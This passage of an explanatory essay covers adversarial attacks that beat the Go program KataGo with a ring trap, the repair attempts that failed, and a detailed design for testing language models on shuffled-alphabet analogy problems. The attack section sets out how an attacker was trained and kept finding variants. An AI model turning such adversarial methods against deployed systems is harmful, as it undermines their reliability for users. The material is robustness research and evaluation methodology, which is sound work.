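A stronger Go program would also beat KataGo without revealing any particular gap in its play, but this attacker is a poor player. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server and ranked as a novice. Under the Elo system, which converts win rates into ratings, winning 97% of games against KataGo implies a lead of about 600 points. That would place the attacker far above every professional, but ordinary amateurs beat it, so no single rating can describe all these results.

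### Isolating the cause

To test whether the ring itself caused KataGo's error, Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by one or two stones. In one pair, changing the colour of one stone broke the ring. This change altered the score by at most one point and did not affect the best move or which groups could survive, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Two sets of neurons in the network also responded very differently to the two positions. They showed no such difference when the researchers moved a stone in a ring that was already broken.

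More search helped in some positions. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move after 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight. They also took five positions from games it had lost while using a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five, so too little search can't be the whole explanation.

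### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker, without further training, against two other programs they expected to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but the attacker was predicting its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's.

A person could adapt the plan better. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same Go server, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat almost anyone. *Human games*, the team's record of these matches, also lists 6 wins in his 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players have since used the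 plan against several more programs.

Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported the result as a rare human win. The win is also evidence that the bot's attack did not depend on an exact sequence of moves that happened to confuse KataGo, because a person could not have turned such a sequence into a plan that works against other programs.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained such rings. By May 2023, a retrained version using only 32 visits won all 50 games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further. It still used rings, and it won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits.

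Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first was Wu's ongoing training of KataGo on selected positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points more directly. Wu had suggested that the original type might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones.

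They then trained a new attacker against each repaired program. These are the attackers' win rates:

| Repaired program | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

Wu had added examples of the attack on the December version to KataGo's training, which cut that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. But the next attacker beat the May version with a larger ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the December version. KataGo gives away two stones, and then a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. That attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it won none of 200 games after Wu added examples of it to the training.

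In the nine rounds of training, KataGo similarly learned to beat each attacker it trained against, but a new attacker could still win by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it. A person would see all of these as the same trick. The training also seems to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, since the original version won 66% of games against the final one.

The vision transformer's failure shows that KataGo's type of network isn't the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method these programs share. A program that plays only against itself may seldom face such rings, so it gets little practice judging them.

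The weakness may still be fixable. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, so Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to generate many varied attacks with less computation. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, and their results don't show whether the 2026 versions have the same weakness.

### Average-case and worst-case tests

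Most item variants test average performance. The researcher decides how to change the problems, draws a sample and counts the failures. A search uses the system's failures so far to choose what to try next. The two methods measure different things. Let *p*(*x*) be how often problem *x* comes up and *s*(*x*) the chance that the system solves it. Then

average-case performance = Σ *p*(*x*) *s*(*x*)

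worst-case performance = the smallest *s*(*x*) in the family.

Suppose a system solves every problem except one, which comes up once in a million times. Its average is 99.9999%, but its worst case is 0. A random sample of 10,000 problems has only about a 1% chance of including the one it fails. In general, a sample of *n* problems misses a failure that occurs with frequency *q* with probability

(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

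KataGo had played about 57 million training games without learning to handle the rings. Many people had used it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

A search can show that a failure exists, but not how often it occurs in normal use. The attacker's 97% win rate is how often KataGo loses to an opponent trained to beat it. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games may never see the failure. Someone who enters it in a tournament against strangers should expect some of them to know how to exploit it.

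An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because whether a search succeeds depends partly on where it starts and how long it runs. In three of the nine rounds, the new attacker did badly against the version of KataGo it had trained to beat, but the attacker from the ninth round beat all of those versions. Another attacker's win rate stalled at 4% against the final version at 4,096 visits, although a different attacker won 59% of its games.

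Researchers are also looking for methods that need less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which doesn't require training an attacker to find situations that a program handles badly.

### Whether the gap means KataGo's skill isn't general

People have blind spots too, but nobody can search for them in the same way, because an attacker can't play a million games against a professional whose memory never changes. A professional who lost to the ring trap would probably recognize it the next time, while KataGo's network doesn't change between games unless someone retrains it. The experiment shows that KataGo has a weakness that people can easily avoid, but not that people have fewer weaknesses than KataGo.

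Perfect play is also too strict a standard. Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, and no person or program plays all of them correctly. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard they call human robustness. It uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything and can hand some of a program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust if the observer can find no point at which that person would consistently and deliberately do much better. KataGo doesn't meet this standard, because amateurs can defend against these attacks almost every time.

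A player can avoid the trap without understanding it. During the original experiment, for example, a very early version of KataGo became harder to beat with a related trick, apparently because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do.

The standard works in only one direction, however. Professionals would fail the reverse test, because KataGo would often do much better if it could take over some of their decisions. KataGo and people have different gaps, and a player can fail this test and still be the stronger one overall.

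Other evidence indicates that KataGo and similar programs are highly skilled. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research by Shin and colleagues which found that human players improved by learning from superhuman Go programs. Researchers also still rely on KataGo's evaluations of positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), for example, uses them to measure the tension in a game.

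Whether KataGo's competence is general therefore depends on the family of problems and the standard of success:

| Meaning of "general at Go" | Does KataGo qualify? |
|---|---|
| Beats people who play in the usual way | Yes |
| Chooses a correct move in every position | No, and neither does anyone else |
| Avoids every blunder that an ordinary player would reliably avoid | No |
| Can judge whether a group will survive, whatever its shape | No |

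The repairs are the best evidence for the last row. A player who understood why one ring was in danger would recognise the danger in a larger ring or one with different stones inside. KataGo trained on many examples and still failed on new versions, so it had not learned a rule that covers all rings, though it may have learned general methods for other parts of the game.

The forum essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes further and argues that a program isn't superhuman if strong human players can beat it. That follows if "superhuman" means that no person can win, but not if it describes results against people who play normally, which is what a percentile from ordinary games would measure. The Levels of AGI scale requires a Superhuman system to be better than all humans, and it would need a rule on whether those humans may prepare for a particular opponent.

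The case shows that a system can outperform every person and still fail at something an ordinary person can handle. It doesn't show how common such gaps are in other AI systems, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

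## Designing an experiment on general competence

Roitblat doesn't say how to design the experiments on generality that he calls for. One possible design combines kinds of evidence that researchers have mostly collected separately. It has nine steps:

1. State the family of problems that the claim covers.
2. List the methods that could produce correct answers, and what each one predicts.
3. Build variants on which those predictions differ.
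4. Give the same problems to people, to find out how much harder the variants are.
5. Remove auxiliary demands, or measure their effect.
6. Keep the problems unpublished until testing is over.
7. Fix the analysis before collecting any data.
8. Test the competence again in a different task.
9. Check the mechanism inside the model, if its parameters are available.

Letter-string analogies are a good test case because researchers have already drawn opposite conclusions from models' scores on them.

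### The claim and its rivals

The claim "the model can reason by analogy" must be made more precise before it can be tested. One testable version is that, given an alphabet in any order and one example of a changed string, the model can find the rule and apply it to another string. Webb and colleagues used six kinds of change: adding the next letter, replacing the last letter with the next one, replacing the first letter with the one before it, removing a repeated letter, correcting a letter that is out of sequence, and sorting. An alphabet of 26 letters has about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> possible orders, so a model can't have stored the answers for more than a tiny fraction of them.

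The claim leaves out the versions with added complications, such as doubled letters. People solve about a third or fewer of those, so their accuracy has little room to fall when the alphabet changes.

The next step is to write down the rival methods. These two problems use letters from the same positions in their respective alphabets. The second uses the shuffled alphabet from *Response*, which begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a.

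- Ordinary: if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?
- Shuffled: if x y l k changes to x y l w, what does t n j r change to?

| Method | Ordinary | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the rule and uses the alphabet in the prompt | i j k m | t n j q |
| Always uses the ordinary alphabet | i j k m | t n j s |
| Copies the new letter from the example | i j k e | t n j w |
| Finds the rule but counts one place too far | i j k n | t n j a |
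| Uses a procedure that works only for letter-string puzzles | i j k m | t n j q |

Three of the five methods give the right answer with the ordinary alphabet. Of these, the one that ignores the prompt fails the shuffled problem, and each wrong answer suggests a different cause. The 2026 paper *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* gives copying a fixed letter as an example of a plausible but unintended rule. Neither problem distinguishes the first method from the last, so the design also needs a different task.

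### Building the variants

A program can generate thousands of such pairs, with a new shuffled alphabet for each, but some of them will be useless. In the alphabet above, p still follows o, so a model that relied on the ordinary alphabet would correctly change g m u o to g m u p. Researchers can find such problems by writing a short program for each rival method and running it on every problem. If the ordinary-alphabet program gets a shuffled problem right, that problem can't test whether a model uses the shuffled alphabet in the prompt.

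Problems that ask the model to remove a repeated letter have the same answer in any alphabet, so they are useless for the main comparison but make a good control. If the model's accuracy falls on them too, it has trouble with unfamiliar-looking prompts even when the order of the alphabet doesn't matter. The prompt should print the alphabet in both conditions, as Lewis and Mitchell did, so that prompts for the ordinary problems aren't shorter.

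Another control leaves out the example and shows only t n j r. A model that still answers t n j q is guessing the most common kind of change. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, describes a similar control that exposed a faulty test. The Winograd Schema Challenge included questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small". Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed either the first half of each sentence or the two candidate nouns, which removed the information needed to work out the answer. Language models still chose the right noun more often than chance, which means word associations had been helping them.

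A shuffled alphabet also makes the correct answer an unusual piece of text. "Embers of autoregression", which Mitchell cites, found that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct output was less likely to occur in its training data, even on an otherwise equivalent task. To measure this effect separately, the experimenter can add ordinary-alphabet problems with uncommon answers. For example, if a d g j changes to a d g m, then b e h k changes to b e h n.

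Some problems have two reasonable answers. In the original study, Webb and colleagues used their own intuition to decide which answer counted as correct. A safer procedure is to try the problems on a separate group of people, drop any they disagree on, and list the acceptable answers before testing any model.

### People and auxiliary demands

Researchers can judge the model's drop in accuracy on the shuffled problems by comparing it with people's. Each person should solve both shuffled and unshuffled problems, with the same instructions and practice example as the model.

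The report of the experiment should also say who the human participants were. Lewis and Mitchell recruited native English speakers from six countries through a website for paid studies, and accepted only those with a perfect approval rating. These people are probably more careful than average, so their scores are a poor estimate of how adults in general would do.

Human accuracy can't reveal a demand that affects only the model. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz give an example from arithmetic in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*. Models process text in pieces called tokens. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, so long numbers can split into pieces that don't line up for addition. Splitting the numbers from right to left greatly improves the model's accuracy, so at least some of its errors come from the format. In letter strings, spaces between the letters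 should prevent most of this trouble, but the experimenter should check.

Trouble finding a letter's place in a shuffled alphabet is a more likely explanation for a model's errors. To test this, the experiment can independently vary whether the prompt prints a number beside each letter and whether the model can reason at length before answering. This gives four versions of every problem, and the model can't run code in any of them. The design would separate the effect of counting from the effect of extra reasoning, which Webb and colleagues' experiment couldn't do. For a fair comparison, people should get the numbered alphabet too.

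### Comparing the two drops

Suppose that the experiment produces these invented results, with 400 independent responses in each of the four cells:

| | Ordinary | Shuffled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 92% | 78% | 14 points |
| People | 85% | 80% | 5 points |

The model loses 9 points more than people do. Each cell adds *p*(1 − *p*)/400 to the variance of that difference, where *p* is the accuracy in the cell, so the standard error is

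√[(0.92 × 0.08 + 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 400] = 0.0365,

or about 3.65 points. The 95% interval is 9 ± 1.96 × 3.65, which runs from about 2 to 16 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the model's larger drop, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The word "independent" matters here. If the 400 responses in each cell came from asking 40 questions ten times each, and responses to the same question correlated at 0.5, the variance would be larger by a factor of

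1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5.

The standard error would rise to 8.6 points and the interval would run from −8 to 26, so the same percentages would no longer show a difference. Increases this large occur in practice. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, cites research in which allowing for repeated questions more than tripled the standard errors.

The simplest remedy is to use more questions and fewer repeats. If repeats are unavoidable, the analysis can resample whole questions instead of single responses, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. When people take the test, their responses also cluster by person. Pairing the problems helps reduce uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating differences question by question when comparing models, and the same method works for comparing two alphabets.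 If some pairs are harder than others in both alphabets, that shared difficulty cancels out of the drop.

The experimenter should fix the number of problems, the prompts, the scoring and the treatment of refusals before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to keep whichever analysis gives the more striking answer. Webb and colleagues did not use a statistical method to set their sample sizes in advance, and when GPT-4 declined to answer, they asked again until it answered. Choosing the best of several prompts, as Lewis and Mitchell did, is reasonable, but the experimenter should make that choice using practice problems that don't count towards the final score.

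*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Nothing has changed between them, so a method that often reports a difference is faulty. The letter-string experiment can add the opposite check by analysing the ordinary-alphabet program as if it were a model. If the analysis fails to detect that program's huge drop, it won't detect a real model's smaller one.

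### Scores near 100%

Comparing drops in percentage points can mislead when one group starts close to the maximum score. Suppose a stronger model falls from 99% to 96% on the shuffled problems while people fall from 80% to 75%. The model has lost fewer points, but its error rate has quadrupled, while people's has risen by only a quarter. The test may also be so easy for a model near 100% that even a large loss of skill would lower its score only slightly.

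Using log-odds reduces this problem. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, *p*/(1 − *p*). In the main example, the model's odds fall from 11.5 to 3.5 and people's from 5.7 to 4. The log-odds drop by 1.18 for the model and 0.35 for people, a difference of 0.83 with a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 1.40. The model lost more on both scales.

The stronger model's accuracy falls by 2 percentage points less than people's, but its log-odds of a correct answer fall by 1.13 more. With 400 responses per cell, neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, partly because the model made only four errors in the cell where it scored 99%.

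Percentage points measure how many extra mistakes a user would see, while comparing log-odds assumes that added difficulty shifts every solver by the same amount on a scale with no upper limit. Neither scale is correct in general, so reporting both shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice. Webb and colleagues already worked in log-odds, using logistic regression with an interaction term to test whether longer steps through the alphabet lowered GPT-4's log-odds of a correct answer more than people's. Replacing step length with the type of alphabet would give the comparison needed here.

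Converting scores to log-odds doesn't help when a score is exactly 100%, because the odds are then infinite. Experimenters can avoid this by choosing problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, but problems hard enough for a leading model of 2026 may be too hard for most people.

### Transfer and mechanism

A model may have practised so many letter strings that it solves them in any alphabet but can't use the same kind of reasoning elsewhere. A test similar to the letter strings could list invented navy ranks from lowest to highest and ask the model to apply a change in one crew to another. A less similar test could use the digit matrices from Webb and colleagues' original study. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can*, a 2026 study, notes that adults easily carry analogies into new domains, and even children seem able to when the domains have a similar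 structure. If people who solve the letter strings also solve the new task, a model with the same competence should too.

The new task needs its own controls. In one of the original analogy tests, the model had to choose which of two stories was more like a third. Lewis and Mitchell reexamined the data and found that GPT-4 was right on 16 of 18 problems when the correct story came first, but on only 11 when it came second. They also noticed that the correct story often matched the third story sentence by sentence, so a model could have chosen it for its surface form. Using each order equally often and rewriting the correct stories would remove these shortcuts.

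Researchers who have the model's parameters can test the first method in the table directly. They could write two prompts that are identical except that q follows r in the first and g follows r in the second. Copying the relevant internal activity from the first run into the second should change the answer from t n j g to t n j q. Copying activity that represents some other letter should not.

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) tested Llama-3.1 70B on Lewis and Mitchell's alphabets and found that accuracy fell as the letter order moved further from the ordinary one. The study then extracted "concept vectors", patterns of internal activity that stand for a concept such as "next". The model did not appear to use the same pattern for shuffled alphabets as for memorized lists. This could mean that it has no single general idea of "next", but the paper notes that only the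 letter-string prompts included the alphabet, which could also explain the difference.

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, a 2026 paper, suggests analysing whether a model's internal representations encode the relations behind an analogy. This is easier than changing the model's internal activity, but it gives weaker evidence because a network can encode information that it doesn't use.

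### Which results would count

To support generality, it isn't enough that the model's drop and people's drop fail to differ significantly, because a small experiment would nearly always produce that result. The plan needs a margin, set in advance, within which a difference is too small to matter. With a margin of 5 points, the possible outcomes include these:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, and the model matches people on the new task | Supports generality for the stated family |
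| The whole interval lies above 5 points, printed positions don't help, and most errors fit the ordinary alphabet | Counts against generality |
| Printed positions remove the gap | The model finds the rules but has trouble locating letters |
| The drops match, but the model does much worse than people on the new task | Supports a method for letter strings only |
| The interval includes both small and large gaps | Decides nothing about the size of the gap |
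| People fail most of the shuffled problems, or the model scores near 100% on everything | Decides little or nothing |

The invented interval of 2 to 16 points falls in the fifth row. The model probably loses more points than people do, but the extra loss could be too small to matter.

The other results are still evidence about the model's method. The ordinary-alphabet program would get none of the selected shuffled problems right, so a model that gets 78% of them right must usually be using the alphabet in the prompt. Its 88 errors are then the most useful data. If 60 of them were the answers the ordinary alphabet gives, the familiar order would be interfering with a method that otherwise works. If most were one place off, miscounting would be the likelier cause.

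A model that passed would have shown competence at finding simple rules in ordered lists, which is only a small part of what people mean by analogy. Anyone making a broader claim would have to define a broader family of problems and test the model on examples from all of it.

### Mitchell, Ivanova and Voudouris

Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* sets out six principles for evaluating AI, which this design mostly follows:

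| Mitchell's principle | Place in the design |
|---|---|
| Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in machines | The list of rivals includes methods that no person would use |
| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for alternatives | Each rival method predicts a different answer |
| Vary the problems to test robustness and generalization | Shuffled alphabets and a new task |
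| Be curious about mechanisms | Analysis of wrong answers, and tests inside the model |
| Separate performance from competence | Printed positions and room to reason |
| Analyse failures and accept negative results | The plan commits the researchers to publishing any outcome |

She illustrates the first principle with photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all seem to be smiling. The baby is probably happy, the monkey is terrified, and the robot is running a program that responds to human faces.

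Mitchell doesn't specify how large a drop must be to count against a model, which the comparison with people and the fixed margin are meant to settle. But she also values replication by rival teams, which no single experiment can provide. In psychology, such teams repeat each other's work with new controls, sometimes for years, as in the dispute over whether infants prefer characters who help others. She considers these exchanges rare in AI research, where reviewers often dismiss replications as lacking novelty. A second team that doubts the first team's conclusion may well think of a rival method missing from the original table.

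Ivanova offers a checklist of fourteen points, half on designing a study and half on interpreting it. The design covers most of them, but a few go beyond it. She recommends testing how a prompt's language, dialect and punctuation affect the results, and warns against letting one language model mark another's free-form answers without checking its marks against human ones. Letter strings can be marked by a program instead of a language model, but an experiment run only in English would not show whether the results hold in other languages.

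She also warns against trusting large sets of questions that nobody has checked. Some of the thousands of questions that online workers wrote for Winogrande contain typos or doubtful assumptions, for example that someone good at mathematics is probably a professor. The problem in which p still follows o shows that even a simple generator needs checking.

Voudouris and colleagues give less detailed instructions. They warn against both overestimating and underestimating a system, and give Clever Hans as an example of overestimating. For underestimating, they describe early experiments in which a researcher moved a reward inside a container while a dog couldn't see where it went. The dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container itself distracted the dogs, and several other kinds of test now suggest that they can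 keep track of hidden objects.

Mitchell gives a similar example. Babies under about nine months don't search for hidden objects. Jean Piaget thought this was because they didn't know the objects still exist, but they may only forget to search or be unable to coordinate the movements. In both cases the evidence came from tasks that made different demands. The letter-string design has only one or a few transfer tasks, so failure there would be weaker evidence than failures on several unrelated tasks.

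### Cost, closed models and later training data

The human responses are affordable. Lewis and Mitchell paid $7 for 14 problems, and Webb and colleagues paid $3 for six, which is 50 cents per problem in both cases. If the model and people really do lose the same amount of accuracy, and their accuracies are like those in the example, an experiment would need about 2,240 independent responses per cell for an 80% chance that the whole interval falls within the 5-point margin. The two human cells would then cost $2,240 before fees. Adding numbered alphabets and a new task would raise the cost, as would the correlation between one person's answers. Lewis and Mitchell did not test people on their hardest symbol problems because of limited funding.

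Collecting the model's answers can also be difficult. Webb and colleagues read GPT-4's longer responses by hand because the format varied, so they used only 120 problems for that part of the study. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), a study of flexible reasoning, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all without extended reasoning. It turned off Qwen3.5's thinking mode because requests kept timing out. The study found that models respond more to how a problem looks than to what it requires, but this may not hold for the same models when they reason at length.

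A company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. GPT-3 was no longer available when Lewis and Mitchell ran their digit-matrix experiments, so they could not test the model whose scores had started the argument. Outsiders also cannot carry out the ninth step on a closed model.

Ivanova sees a case for abandoning cognitive tests of closed models, but doubts that researchers will, since these models are often the most capable and the most widely used. She suggests prioritizing open models in basic research and using closed ones mainly for practical questions, such as which tasks people can trust them with. Researchers can also use open models to check older claims. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models: A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*, repeated part of Webb and colleagues' study with Mixtral-8x7B and confirmed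 the main effects on digit matrices. Because Mixtral's weights are open, other researchers can rerun that experiment on exactly the same model.

Keeping the problems secret is harder with a closed model, because testing it means sending them to the company that made it. The experimenter can either use each set of problems only once or ask the company to agree not to keep them. Other researchers must eventually see the problems too, so the experimenter can publish a digital fingerprint of the problem file before testing and the file itself afterwards. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered a problem, so readers can confirm that the experimenter didn't swap any after seeing the results.

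Once published, the problems may enter the training data of later models. New alphabets give limited protection, because puzzles of this form have been public since 2023 and a model released in 2026 may have been trained on them. For such a model, success on a newly written transfer task would be better evidence of general competence than success on another shuffled alphabet.
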